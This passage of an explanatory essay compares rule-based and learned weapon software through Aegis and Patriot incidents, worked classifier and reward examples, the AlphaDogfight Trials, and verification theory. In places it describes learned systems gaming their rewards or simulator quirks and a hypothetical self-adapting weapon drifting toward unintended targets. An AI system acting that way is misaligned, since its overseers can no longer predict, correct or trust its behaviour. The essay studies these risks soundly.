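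One explanation is "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously reinterpret or ignore whatever does not fit. Ding gives more weight to the displays. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that developed Aegis, had urged his managers to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. They objected that screen space was limited, that operators might have too much to read and that the radar's beam could distort the figure. Without that figure, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper during combat. Some may also have mistaken a falling range for a falling altitude.

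A reconstruction by Kristen Dotterway, a US naval officer, suggests a further source of confusion. The Vincennes had labelled the airliner as track 4474, while another American ship had labelled it 4131. Aegis apparently merged the two tracks, kept 4131 and reused 4474 for a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. A crew member who then asked about 4474 would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft, which was descending, instead of the airliner.

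If the reconstruction is right, a preprogrammed rule for tidying up duplicate tracks contributed to the crew's error. The rule worked as written, but the program did not alert the operators to the new track number. That is a good reason to blame the display and its designers as well as the crew. Aegis left the decision to attack to the captain, so the error is not evidence that a computer chose to attack an airliner.

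### Shootdowns reported in 2025 and 2026

Recent incidents are harder to classify because much of the evidence is still secret or incomplete. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that Navy investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. *Iran war* (Abraham) adds that they also found inadequate internal checks and poor cohesion among naval units. Like the Tornado inquiry's findings, these describe a poorly supported crew, but they do not identify a written firing rule as the cause.

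In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspect at least one Kuwaiti fighter. If they are right, a pilot fired, so this was not another Patriot case and we can learn little from it about preprogrammed weapons.

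A week later an explosion over homes in Bahrain injured 32 people, including children. Bahrain and the United States blamed an Iranian drone, but Bahrain later acknowledged that a Patriot missile was involved, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Arms Control Wonk's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* concludes with confidence that an interceptor flew low over the neighbourhood, and judges the damage broadly consistent with its warhead exploding there. It is unclear whether a rule, a fault or a decision by the crew sent the interceptor there, so it is too early to count the explosion as a failure of preprogrammed tactics.

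### Why a fixed rule repeats its mistakes

A crew that nearly fired on a friendly jet one night would probably recognise the jet if it flew the same approach the next night, but a deterministic program in the same state would repeat the mistake until somebody changed the program or a setting.

A rule built on thresholds gives the same answer for every set of readings within them, so an error can recur even though real readings never match exactly. The Tornado's particular speed and height did not matter, because any friendly aircraft that met the broad criteria and did not reply would have received the same label. One badly drawn condition therefore creates a whole class of errors, and broader conditions produce more of them.

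Every copy of the program has the same errors. A second Patriot battery with the same criteria and settings could therefore have helped the Tornado only if it had different information, such as a view from another angle or a link to air traffic control.

Repetition also helps an enemy, who can learn roughly what triggers a weapon and then avoid those conditions or imitate them with a decoy of little value. The ARI paper quotes Scharre's warning that an autonomous system whose behaviour others can predict is open to "behavioral hacking".

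The enemy can exploit this weakness only to a limited extent. In wartime, it may lose aircraft or missiles while observing a weapon's responses, and those responses may depend on settings it cannot see. Armed forces keep these settings secret and can change them, which makes old observations less useful. A change can also confuse a force's own people, as happened with the standby launchers in Iraq.

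### Tracing an error and correcting every copy

A preprogrammed system repeats an error whenever the same conditions recur, which makes the error easier to find. If a recorder has stored the program's starting state and every input, engineers can rerun the engagement and get the same result. They can then change one condition at a time until the wrong label disappears. For a case like the Tornado, they might tighten the limits on the flight profile, then replay recorded tracks of friendly aircraft and simulated missiles to see how many of each the system would now classify as missiles. Learned systems are harder to examine this way. ARI, which wants tighter controls on AI weapons, concedes that accidents with the older preprogrammed systems followed a logic that was "retrospectively legible".

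A correction can then go to the whole fleet. Teaching 60 crews to recognise a certain false alarm takes 60 courses, and some crew members will forget the lesson or leave. A corrected condition works on every machine that receives it for as long as it stays installed. This advantage over human judgement grows with the number of machines.

Reconstructing a program's decision depends on good records. The Defense Science Board found that data on the Patriot incidents were often insufficient to determine the exact causes. The RAF board could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met but could only infer why its transponder was silent. Replaying a program shows why it gave a certain output for certain inputs, but not why an input was missing or what an officer meant by "ready".

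Even after the error is found, somebody has to decide that it matters and install the correction in time. The corrected timing software for the Patriot reached Dhahran on 26 February 1991, the day after the Scud hit the barracks.

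## How learning systems differ from written rules

Engineers could correct the Patriot's clock because someone had written the faulty arithmetic into the code, where they could find it. A learning system's mistakes often can't be traced to a particular line of code. People choose the data, the objective and the training procedure, but training sets the numbers, called weights, that determine the program's responses.

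### Telling a tank from a truck

Suppose a robot measures vehicles from above and has to tell tanks from trucks. A programmer who knows that tanks are wide for their length might write this rule (all the figures in this example are invented):

```
IF   width is above 3.2 m
AND  length is below 8 m
THEN label it "tank"
OTHERWISE label it "truck"
```

The programmer has decided which measurements matter, how to combine them and where the limits lie.

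In supervised learning, people instead give a training procedure many examples with the correct answer attached to each. They also choose a formula with adjustable weights, here *a* and *b*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *a* × (width − 3) + *b* × (length − 7.5).

The score lies between 0 and 1, and the program labels the vehicle a tank if the score is above 0.5. Both weights start at zero, so every vehicle scores 0.5 at first. After each example, the procedure calculates the error, which is the correct answer (1 for a tank, 0 for a truck) minus the score. It then adds the error times (width − 3) to *a*, and the error times (length − 7.5) to *b*.

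The first example is a tank 3.6 metres wide and 7 metres long. It scores 0.5 when it should score 1, so the weight on width, *a*, becomes 0.30 and the weight on length, *b*, becomes −0.25. The second is a truck 2.5 metres wide and 8 metres long. It scores 0.43 when it should score 0, so the weights change to 0.52 and −0.47. The same tank would now score 0.63 and the same truck 0.38. After two examples, the program treats width as evidence for a tank and length as evidence against one, though nobody wrote that rule.

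Suppose thousands more examples bring the weights to 6 and −2, and the developers stop there. The two programs then disagree about some vehicles:

| Vehicle | Measured size | Written rule | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in the open | 3.6 m × 7 m | Tank | 0.99 |
| Tank partly under a net | 3.1 m × 6.8 m | Truck | 0.88 |
| Bulldozer | 3.1 m × 6 m | Truck | 0.97 |

The written rule misses the tank under the net because the tank's measured width is 10 centimetres too small. The learned formula lets a short length make up for that, so it classifies this tank correctly. But the same trade-off gives a bulldozer a higher score than the half-hidden tank. Perhaps the developers had no bulldozers among their examples. Their choice of data has the same effect as a badly written condition in a rule, but it is harder to spot because the omission isn't in the program.

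### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning works without correct answers. The program tries out actions, and a formula that people have chosen rewards or penalises the results.

Suppose the robot first sees a vehicle from the front, where tanks and trucks look alike. It can label the vehicle at once or drive round for a side view, which always settles the matter. The developers award 10 points for a correct label. They deduct 10 for calling a tank a truck, 50 for calling a truck a tank, and 1 for driving round. If 60% of the vehicles are tanks, the three options earn these averages:

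- "tank" at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14
- "truck" at once: 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2
- a side view first: 10 − 1 = 9

The program has to discover these averages by trial and error. After each attempt it adjusts its estimate for the option it tried:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (reward − old estimate).

This has the same form as the formula for updating a radar track. With *k* = 0.1, the estimate for taking a side view rises from 0 to 0.9, then to 1.71, and eventually settles at 9. The program ends up taking a side view before it assigns a label, although nobody wrote an instruction to do so.

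If the developers raise the penalty for driving round from 1 point to 15, perhaps only to save fuel, getting a side view will earn −5 points on average. The program will then learn to call every vehicle a truck without looking.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2020, the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran the best-known contest between learned and hand-written tactics to find out whether programs could learn to dogfight (fight another aircraft at close range). *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the organisers' side. Eight teams wrote or trained programs to fly a simulated F-16 against one opponent at a time. Two preliminary trials and a scrimmage led up to a three-day final that August.

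A simulated jet did damage by keeping its opponent within a narrow cone in front of its own nose, at a range of 500 to 3,000 feet, rather than by firing a real gun. It did more damage at closer range. A jet lost if it ran out of health or flew below 1,000 feet.

The organisers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built practice opponents of both kinds. Two of their hand-written tactics amounted to this:

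```
IF   the opponent is more than 10 miles away
AND  less than 60 degrees off the nose
THEN fly straight at it at full speed

IF   the opponent is closing in from behind
THEN slow down sharply so that it overshoots
```

The organisers' most advanced opponent learned by self-play. It fought older copies of itself, and each time it won often enough, the training system saved a new copy for it to fight. The organisers likened their small state machine to a novice pilot and the self-play program to an expert. This comparison is weak evidence about written rules in general, because the state machine was a practice opponent with a handful of tactics, much simpler than TacAir-Soar with its 5,000 rules.

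Heron Systems, a small company, won the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, beating Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. It had beaten Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 in the semi-final. Its program then won all five fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course. Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the course 5–0, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021).

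Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that Heron trained its program for about five weeks, on at least four billion examples, against a league of 102 other programs. The program won largely by firing head-on with very precise aim. GTRI (2020), the Georgia Tech institute whose entry came sixth, notes that fighter pilots don't typically do this.

#### How the hand-written entries placed

The organisers of the AlphaDogfight Trials sorted the entries into pure machine learning, hybrids and expert systems (programs built from rules that human experts supply), but did not say which team belonged to which group. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) gives the final order as Heron, Lockheed, Aurora, PhysicsAI, SoarTech, GTRI, EpiSci and Perspecta.

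All of the top three used reinforcement learning. Tech Monitor quotes Ben Bell, Heron's lead machine learning engineer, as saying that the team did not try to add expert systems. Lockheed trained its program with rewards that drew on pilots' knowledge. Aurora's entry combined reinforcement learning with expert systems and rule-based methods, according to Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues (2021) in *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)*.

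GTRI also used rewards, but the methods behind the other four entries are unclear. Developers of TacAir-Soar helped found SoarTech, which placed fifth, but the standings don't show that it entered a purely rule-based program. Learned programs therefore won the trials, but it is unknown how well a purely hand-written one did.

#### Where people shaped the winners' behaviour

Lockheed's program shows how much people still decide when a machine learns its own tactics. Its developers, Pope and colleagues, trained one network to seek a safe position behind the opponent, another to take aggressive shots and a third to take cautious ones. A fourth network chose among them ten times a second. The developers designed the rewards from separate parts, including bonuses for pointing at the opponent and penalties for flying too low or too close. They also chose the starting positions and the practice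 opponents.

To give two of the specialists more practice at shooting, the developers made each aircraft ten times as hard to destroy during their training. They also gave the program no information about how much health its opponent had left. In the final, the program tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet to gain a better position for the next pass, while Heron's program kept shooting. Many fights ended with Heron's jet almost destroyed. Pope and colleagues suspect that, with this setup, they "inadvertently trained" their program to give away near victories.

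GTRI's researchers interviewed fighter pilots and turned the answers into mathematics for their program. They were pleasantly surprised when the program learned behaviour they hadn't taught it. Such behaviour might be less welcome in a weapon, because reviewers would have to find it before an enemy or a civilian encountered it.

#### How far the result carried over

The programs received perfect information about both aircraft, with no sensor noise, while Banger used a virtual-reality headset. Banger also had habits from training flights, where safety rules forbid passing within 500 feet of another jet. Both aircraft routinely broke that limit in the simulation. DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, also suggested in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) that the winning program might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact"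 of the simulator.

These are good reasons to doubt that the program would have beaten Banger 5–0 in real aircraft in 2020, but weaker reasons to doubt the method, since later programs have flown real aircraft.

### A frozen model is also fixed

A trained neural network, the usual form of a learned model, is as deterministic as a set of written rules. It is a long chain of simple formulas like the one for tanks and trucks, and running it means multiplying and adding the same weights in the same order. A tank measuring 3.6 by 7 metres will score 0.99 every time. People often say that learned models are not deterministic. ARI, for example, writes that neural networks "are not deterministic algorithms". Some programs do choose among actions at random, but their developers add that step, and a programmer could add it to written rules as well.

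The programs at AlphaDogfight were frozen in this sense, because the organisers did not let them learn during the events. Banger could learn, and in the last fight he tried leading his opponent down toward the 1,000-foot limit. Earlier versions of Heron's program had flown through this limit in almost half of their defensive situations, but further training had fixed the fault by the final, and the tactic failed.

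Whether a trained network behaves the same way every time also depends on the hardware. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks on identical inputs with different types of graphics processor, and the outputs differed by about one part in a million. They suspect that the processors rounded numbers differently. The program issued 50 commands a second, or 15,000 in a full five-minute fight, and each small difference changed the aircraft's position and therefore the next input. Sometimes this turned a win into a loss. The team reduced the problem by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the commands to two.

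In the notation *f*(*s*, *x*), *f* includes how the processor rounds numbers, so a different processor amounts to a slightly different program. Written rules have the same weakness when they use rounded arithmetic. Rounding also caused the Patriot's clock error at Dhahran.

A frozen model differs from written rules in that nobody wrote its responses and nobody can readily read them. An engineer can interpret two weights, but each of Lockheed's specialist networks had 12,288 units in its hidden layer, and every unit had its own weight for every input. With only 50 inputs, that would be 614,400 weights before counting the output side. Printing them all would not show a developer when the aircraft will break off an attack.

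### Learning in the field

Learning in the field also means that a robot's decisions are no longer fixed in advance. Suppose the tank-and-truck program keeps adjusting its weights after deployment and fires only at scores above 0.8. It scores the bulldozer at 0.97, and an operator stops it and enters the correct answer. The same procedure as before then changes the weights from 6 and −2 to about 5.9 and −0.54.

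The bulldozer's score drops, as the operator wanted. But the tank under the net drops too, from 0.88 to 0.72, so the robot will no longer fire at it. One correction has changed the response to a vehicle that the operator never mentioned, and two robots that started out identical will now respond differently if only one of them met the bulldozer. (Real training procedures make smaller adjustments, but the side effects remain.)

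Learning in the field also requires feedback, which is scarce in battle. A munition that destroys itself cannot learn from the hit, and a drone that attacks a vehicle may never get reliable information about what the vehicle was. An enemy could also deliberately supply misleading examples.

It is unclear whether any weapon in service learns in this way. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that self-adapting weapons could change in ways their operators cannot monitor. Their example is an imagined weapon that gradually shifts from targeting military supplies to targeting bridges and power plants, and they name no fielded weapon that has done this.

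A robot advertised as "adaptive" does not necessarily learn while it is in use. Developers can collect recordings from the front, retrain a model at their offices and send out a new version every week, with each version staying fixed during use. Testers can then examine the new weights before anyone relies on them, if the weekly schedule leaves time.

### AI-flown aircraft

The successor to AlphaDogfight put learned programs into a real jet, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. In 2023 it flew the first dogfights between an AI-controlled fighter and one with a human pilot, but the US Air Force would not say who won (The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight*). In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force rode in an AI-piloted F-16, according to Johns Hopkins APL. Chinese military researchers have reported that an AI beat a human in a real dogfight between two small uncrewed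 aircraft, one of which the human flew from the ground (FLYING's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*).

In 2025 the German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a Gripen E fighter with Helsing's Centaur program in control and a safety pilot on board. The exercise went well beyond the gun duels of 2020 to combat beyond visual range, where aircraft fight with radar and missiles. Centaur manoeuvred the jet and signalled to the pilot when to fire. A system can therefore learn to fly an attack without being permitted to launch a weapon, and the test's designers left that decision to a person.

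These test flights show that learned programs can control real aircraft with real sensors, but none of them was combat. Test ranges have safety limits, and the opponents there are not trying to kill anyone.

### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

Combat use of learning systems is most advanced in small drones, which are cheap to replace. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Conroy, 2024) describes forces adapting commercial drones with AI in conflicts from Ukraine to Sudan. In Ukraine, the most common purpose is to overcome jamming. An operator flies the drone toward a vehicle and marks the vehicle on the screen. Image software then keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres, where the radio link is most likely to fail.

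Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance to a target chosen by a person raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and it is little evidence of how well a machine would choose targets. Under the American definition, a drone with this guidance is semi-autonomous, like the Fido torpedo.

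Some drones may go further. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using a small commercial computer. This is an enemy's description of captured equipment. The drone's components could support target selection, but how often it picks a target without help, or picks the right one, cannot be determined from them.

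The label "AI-guided" does not reliably indicate what kind of software a drone uses. One drone can follow a marked vehicle with an older method that compares patches of successive images and requires no training, while another may use a trained network for the same job. The two could behave alike on a clear day but fail in different ways when smoke crosses the image.

### Learned recognition and written firing rules

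Recognition is hard to write as rules, because nobody can list every pattern of pixels that a tank might produce. A geographical boundary or a time limit is easy to write and matters too much to leave to training. A hybrid like the earlier one, with a marked area and a learned score for "tank", uses each method where it fits:

```
IF   the network's score for "tank" is above 0.9
AND  the vehicle is inside the permitted area
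AND  the time limit has not expired
AND  no hold-fire order is in force
THEN permit the attack
```

The last three conditions apply regardless of the network's output. Suppose the network mistakes 1% of trucks for tanks. If there are 200 trucks in the permitted area and 5,000 in a nearby town, the boundary prevents about 50 mistaken attacks in the town but allows about two in the permitted area. Those two meet every written condition, because the first condition is met whenever the network identifies a vehicle as a tank.

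The bulldozer's score of 0.97 was above the threshold of 0.9, but raising the threshold to 0.99 may not help much. Developers can take a score of 0.9 to mean that nine in ten vehicles with that score are tanks only if they have checked the scores against many vehicles of the kind the weapon will meet.

Hussain and colleagues describe another hybrid design, in which a "master" program hands control to separate parts for gaining a firing position, tracking and aiming. The parts learned these skills through training, but people decided how to divide the work, so an observer can at least see which part is active. Their slides end with the remark that performance and interpretability "are hard to balance".

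Hybrids are not unusual among developers. The AlphaDogfight organisers gave them their own category, and Heron's developers said that competitors had tried to combine learning with hand-programmed expert systems, according to The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*. Aegis may count as a hybrid in service, since machine learning now helps filter its radar data before the crew's written doctrine settings apply.

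A reliable estimate of the share of weapons in service that use learning would require knowing which parts of each program are learned, and armed forces have good reasons to keep that secret. Pope and colleagues report that at the time of the trials, the autonomous flight software in use, such as autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems, was still limited to deterministic, rule-based methods. They attributed this to a lack of trust in AI.

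### When conditions change

A learned model can fail badly when its inputs differ from its training examples. Engineers call this mismatch distributional shift. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse in Russia or Germany because the landscape differs. Colijn and Podar add that a model may lose accuracy during a long war as the surroundings change or soldiers get new uniforms, though neither source measures the loss.

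Tests on ordinary photographs give some idea of how much accuracy learning systems can lose on unfamiliar images. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new pictures. That year Andrei Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unexpected places, such as a chair lying on its side. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

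Later models trained on much larger and more varied datasets have done far better on ObjectNet, so those figures don't reflect the best current systems. They are still a reason for caution about a small model that has to fit on a cheap drone and was trained on only a few thousand images of one front. Neither test included camouflage or enemy deception.

A change of opponent can matter as much as a change of surroundings. In 100 fights against one opponent, an early version of Lockheed's dogfighting program won 56 and lost 18. Against another, with the same weights, it won 46 and lost 45. The team's final entry, after further training and redesign, beat the second opponent 62 to 26. A success rate for such a program therefore means little without a description of the opponent.

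Written rules can also fail when vehicles change, and which program works better depends on the change. If tank crews weld on cages against drones, making each tank 8.3 metres long, the written rule from the start of this section classifies every one as a truck, because its limit is 8 metres. The learned formula still gives them 0.88 and classifies them as tanks. If trucks 8.5 metres long appear with snowploughs 3.4 metres wide, the written rule correctly classifies them as trucks, but the learned formula gives them 0.60 and classifies them as tanks.

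Older software can also fail without warning. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw an ordinary missile symbol, with nothing to mark it as doubtful. ARI therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it argues that learned systems fail without the warning signs that operators of older software knew how to recognise. Conroy makes a more useful comparison, saying that close-in guns such as the Phalanx can be highly reliable within a narrow range of behaviour, while systems fed by machine learning can be very unreliable. Part of that difference comes from the jobs the systems do, since a missile over open sea is much easier to pick out than a tank in a village, whichever method the designers use.

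Written rules have a clearer advantage after a failure, because they are easier to correct. An engineer who hears about the caged tanks can find the 8-metre limit in a minute and raise it to 9. The engineer can also see from the conditions that trucks with snowploughs will now count as tanks, and add an exception before releasing the change. With the learned version, the developers have to collect and label pictures of caged tanks and snowploughs, retrain the model, and retest it on every other vehicle, because retraining may have changed how it classifies those too.

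## Whether reading the code can predict the robot's decisions

An engineer who finds an 8-metre limit in a rule can work out which vehicles it excludes before the robot meets any of them. Even so, reading the whole program may not be enough to predict everything the robot will do.

The best argument for this view rests on determinism. In a deterministic program, the state and the current reading settle both the output and the next state:

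output*ₖ* = *f*(*sₖ*, *xₖ*)

*sₖ*₊₁ = *g*(*sₖ*, *xₖ*)

Here *k* counts the program's cycles, and *g* is the part of the code that updates the state. Anyone who has the code, the starting state and the readings can calculate each output and state in turn, to the end of the engagement. The easiest way is to run a copy of the program, but a case with three tracks and one broken transponder can be worked out by hand.

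The UK Ministry of Defence relied on this reasoning when it called the output of an automated system predictable. *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control* (Pilling, 2015), a review for the Australian defence department, likewise describes the outputs of such systems as fully determined by their inputs, unless designers have deliberately added randomness.

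Someone who has the robot's code, starting state and sensor readings can in principle work out what it will decide, and nobody can do the same for a human gunner. But a person who has only read the code doesn't have the starting state or the readings.

### Readings that nobody has yet

An analyst who knows the imaginary gun's whole program may still be able to give only the probability that it will put a friendly jet with a dead transponder on its engagement list. The program contains nothing random, but the radar's reading of the jet's speed may differ from the speed the analyst expects. If the expected speed is about 245 metres per second and the readings are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10, the chance that the reading exceeds the gun's threshold of 250 is about 31%.

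In war, the enemy's actions determine many of the sensor readings, so firmly predicting the robot's decisions would also require knowing the enemy's plans. Reading the code does allow the kind of conditional prediction that legal reviewers rely on, such as that the gun will fire if the robot receives certain readings.

Pilling separates systems partly by their inputs. In what he calls an automation, the designers understand every input and its range. An autonomous system can receive inputs that nobody foresaw, so its designers cannot fully predict its outputs. He classes TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, as an automation because its designers could specify which inputs lead to which outputs.

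Someone who reads the code of a robot with written rules can calculate its response even to a situation nobody imagined, because the program has a response to every number its radar can produce. But the reader cannot tell from the code alone whether that response will be a mistake.

### Timing, random numbers and faults

Many robots run several processes at once, and their relative timing can change the result. Suppose one process updates a track's position and then its speed, while another reads the track and applies the firing rule. A jet has just slowed from 260 to 240 metres per second. If the second process reads the track between the two updates, it gets the new position with the old speed and puts the jet on the list. Reading the track a few microseconds later would have kept the jet off the list. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and the source code may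 not determine which one occurs.

Programmers call this a race condition. They can prevent it by locking the track during an update, or by giving every process a fixed time slot, which uses some extra computing power but makes the order of events the same on every run.

Random numbers don't always prevent someone who reads the code from predicting the robot's decisions. Most programs generate them with a formula from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce the whole sequence. If the program takes its seed from electrical noise or the exact time of day, nobody knows it beforehand. Pilling lists optimisation, fairness and secrecy as reasons for adding randomness. A weapon's designers might want it for secrecy, to make the weapon's patterns of behaviour harder to learn.

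Hardware faults can also make a robot depart from its code. A computer stores the number 250 as the binary digits 11111010. If radiation flips the first digit, the number becomes 122, and a gun with a minimum target speed of 250 metres per second can fire at objects moving at about half that speed. Memory with error correction repairs most such flips, and some aircraft carry several computers that vote on each output.

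The formula still holds if we count the order of the steps, the seed and the flipped digit as inputs too. The program is then deterministic again, but nobody knows those inputs before the engagement.

### Robots that react to one another

Another robot is a particularly awkward source of inputs, because it may be responding to the first one. Imagine two armies that each place an armed robot on their own side of a border, with the same two rules:

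```
IF   an armed object is within 500 m     -> aim the gun at it
IF   an object is aiming a gun this way  -> fire
```

Suppose two armies each program a robot to aim at any enemy robot within 500 metres, and to fire only if something aims at it. If the two robots patrol within 500 metres of each other, each will aim, detect the other's aim, and fire. Each program looks defensive by itself, and neither contains an instruction to start a battle. Someone who read both would quickly see the danger, but the armies keep their code secret from each other.

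In a harmless commercial case from 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed a textbook about flies listed on Amazon at an absurd price. One seller's program appeared to set its price each day at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival's program appeared to set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Both rules were simple multiplications with no figure in the millions, but together they raised both prices by about 27% each round, and the more expensive copy reached $23.7 million before someone intervened.

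Robots on the same side can also interact badly, as the Missouri's chaff and the Jarrett's gun did in 1991. An armed force can at least read all of its own programs together, but each added robot multiplies the number of joint states. Ten robots with 1,000 states each have 10³⁰ joint states.

### Turing on surprise

Someone who has the robot's code, its state and every input must still do the calculation to predict its decision. The British mathematician Alan Turing discussed this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in response to an objection he drew from Ada Lovelace. She had written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. One version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us.

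"Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," Turing replied. He blamed himself, because he often rushed and took risks when working out what to expect. He also said the objection falsely assumes that a person who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. Turing expected critics to answer that the surprise reflects only on the person and is no credit to the machine. That answer bears on whether machines can think, but it doesn't make a weapon any easier to predict.

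In the same paper, Turing was optimistic about prediction in principle. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined that someone who knew the complete state of the universe could calculate its future. Turing thought that predicting a digital computer this way was closer to practical. In the physical world, moving one electron slightly might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A digital machine has separate states with nothing in between, so reasonably accurate knowledge of its state at one moment is enough to predict the next.

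Reading the code can predict what the computer will do with a given sensor reading, but not what the robot will do in the field, because small physical disturbances can change the reading. A gust of wind can turn a reading of 249 into 251, which may be enough to change the robot's decision.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Two theorems seem to rule out predicting the robot's decisions from its code. One concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. No single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. The result goes back to a 1936 paper by Turing.

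To prove this, suppose such a procedure, *H*, exists. We could then write a program *D* that takes the text of any program *P* and uses *H* to find out whether *P* stops when given its own text as input. If *P* would stop, *D* goes into an endless loop; otherwise, *D* stops. When *D* is given its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it runs for ever. This is impossible, so *H* cannot exist.

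The result also applies to weapons. If a program has no command to fire, we can add one that runs as soon as the program would otherwise stop. The new program fires if and only if the original stops. A procedure that could tell for every program whether it ever fires would therefore solve the halting problem.

Henry Rice generalised this in a 1953 paper. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether the program has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

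Both theorems rule out a procedure that works for *every* program. They don't rule out predicting a particular robot, since an engineer then has only one program to understand. Programmers write code that other people can follow, and most of it is nothing like *D*.

Both theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no robot has. Suppose a deterministic program has only *N* possible states and receives no new input. If it is still running after *N* steps, it must have repeated a state. It does the same thing each time it reaches that state, so it will loop forever. We can therefore find out whether it stops by running it for *N* steps.

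Because the robot takes sensor input, we have to follow every possible reading from the starting state to the state it leads to, then do the same from each new state until no more turn up. A digital sensor has a finite number of readings, so the search must end. We then have a list of every reachable state and can check whether the robot fires in any state where it should not.

### Counting the states

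The trouble with this method is the size of *N*. Consider a small controller with 20 yes-or-no flags and 10 timers, each of which can take 100 values. The number of states is

2²⁰ × 100¹⁰ ≈ 10²⁶.

All the robot's flags and timers would fit in 12 bytes of memory, but a computer that checked a billion combinations of their values every second would need more than 3 billion years to check them all. In 1950, Turing put the number of states of the computer then running at Manchester at about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, and a modern robot has far more.

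But this is only the cost of visiting the states one at a time. A proof can cover all of them at once. Suppose the controller has a safety flag, and the only line in the program that can send the firing command is this:

```
fire = target_approved AND NOT safety_flag
```

If the flag is set, "NOT safety_flag" is false, so the whole expression is false whatever the other 19 flags and 10 timers contain. A reader can tell in a few seconds that the program never sends the command if the flag is set when this line runs, in any of the 10²⁶ states.

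The proof holds only if no other line can fire the gun, so somebody has to search the rest of the program for such a line. Even then, the gun fires if another process sets the flag a microsecond after this line reads it. The line also doesn't guarantee that anything will set the flag when a friendly jet approaches.

Reading the code can therefore establish one property of a program with complete certainty while leaving most of its behaviour unpredicted. A commander may often need only that property. For example, knowing that a gun cannot fire into the harbour is more useful than knowing its exact state at a given future time.

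### Model checking and theorem proving

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. There are two main ways to do it.

In model checking, engineers describe the system as a set of states and transitions and write down a property it should always have. A tool then searches the reachable states. If it finds one that breaks the property, it prints the steps that led there.

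The Patriot's accidental launch in April 2003 makes a good small example. A much simplified model needs three facts: whether the battery is in manual or automatic mode, whether the launchers are on standby or ready, and whether the computer has a missile track. That makes eight states. The system launches when it is in automatic mode, with launchers ready and a missile track. The property to check is that nothing launches until an officer orders it to fire. Starting from automatic mode, standby and no track, a model checker would find a violation in two steps:

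```
1. a missile track appears (true or false)
2. an officer orders the launchers to ready  -> LAUNCH
```

A computer could have run the check almost instantly, but someone had to think to ask for it. The property became important only when commanders in Iraq started using standby to hold fire.

Realistic models are far larger, so the tools process many states at once. A formula such as "automatic mode and launchers ready" represents every state that fits it, whatever the timers contain, and the tool can calculate which states follow from all of them together. In 1990 Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues used such formulas to check systems with more than 10²⁰ states. The technique works well only when the system is regular enough for short formulas to describe it.

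Theorem proving uses logical argument instead of searching the states. To prove that a gun never fires more than 100 rounds in an engagement, we can argue by induction. The counter of rounds fired starts at zero, and every line that fires a round first checks that the counter is below 100 and then adds one. So if the count is at most 100 before any step, it is at most 100 afterwards, and therefore it always is. A program called a proof checker confirms each step of the argument. This method can handle continuous quantities, such as the positions of aircraft, but a person has traditionally had to find the argument.

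### What researchers proved about ACAS X

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, is a civil system, but like a Phalanx gun it tracks approaching objects, predicts where they will go and chooses a response within seconds. It advises the pilot, for example, to climb, to descend or to stop doing either, and the pilot carries out the advice. Its purpose is to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which another aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

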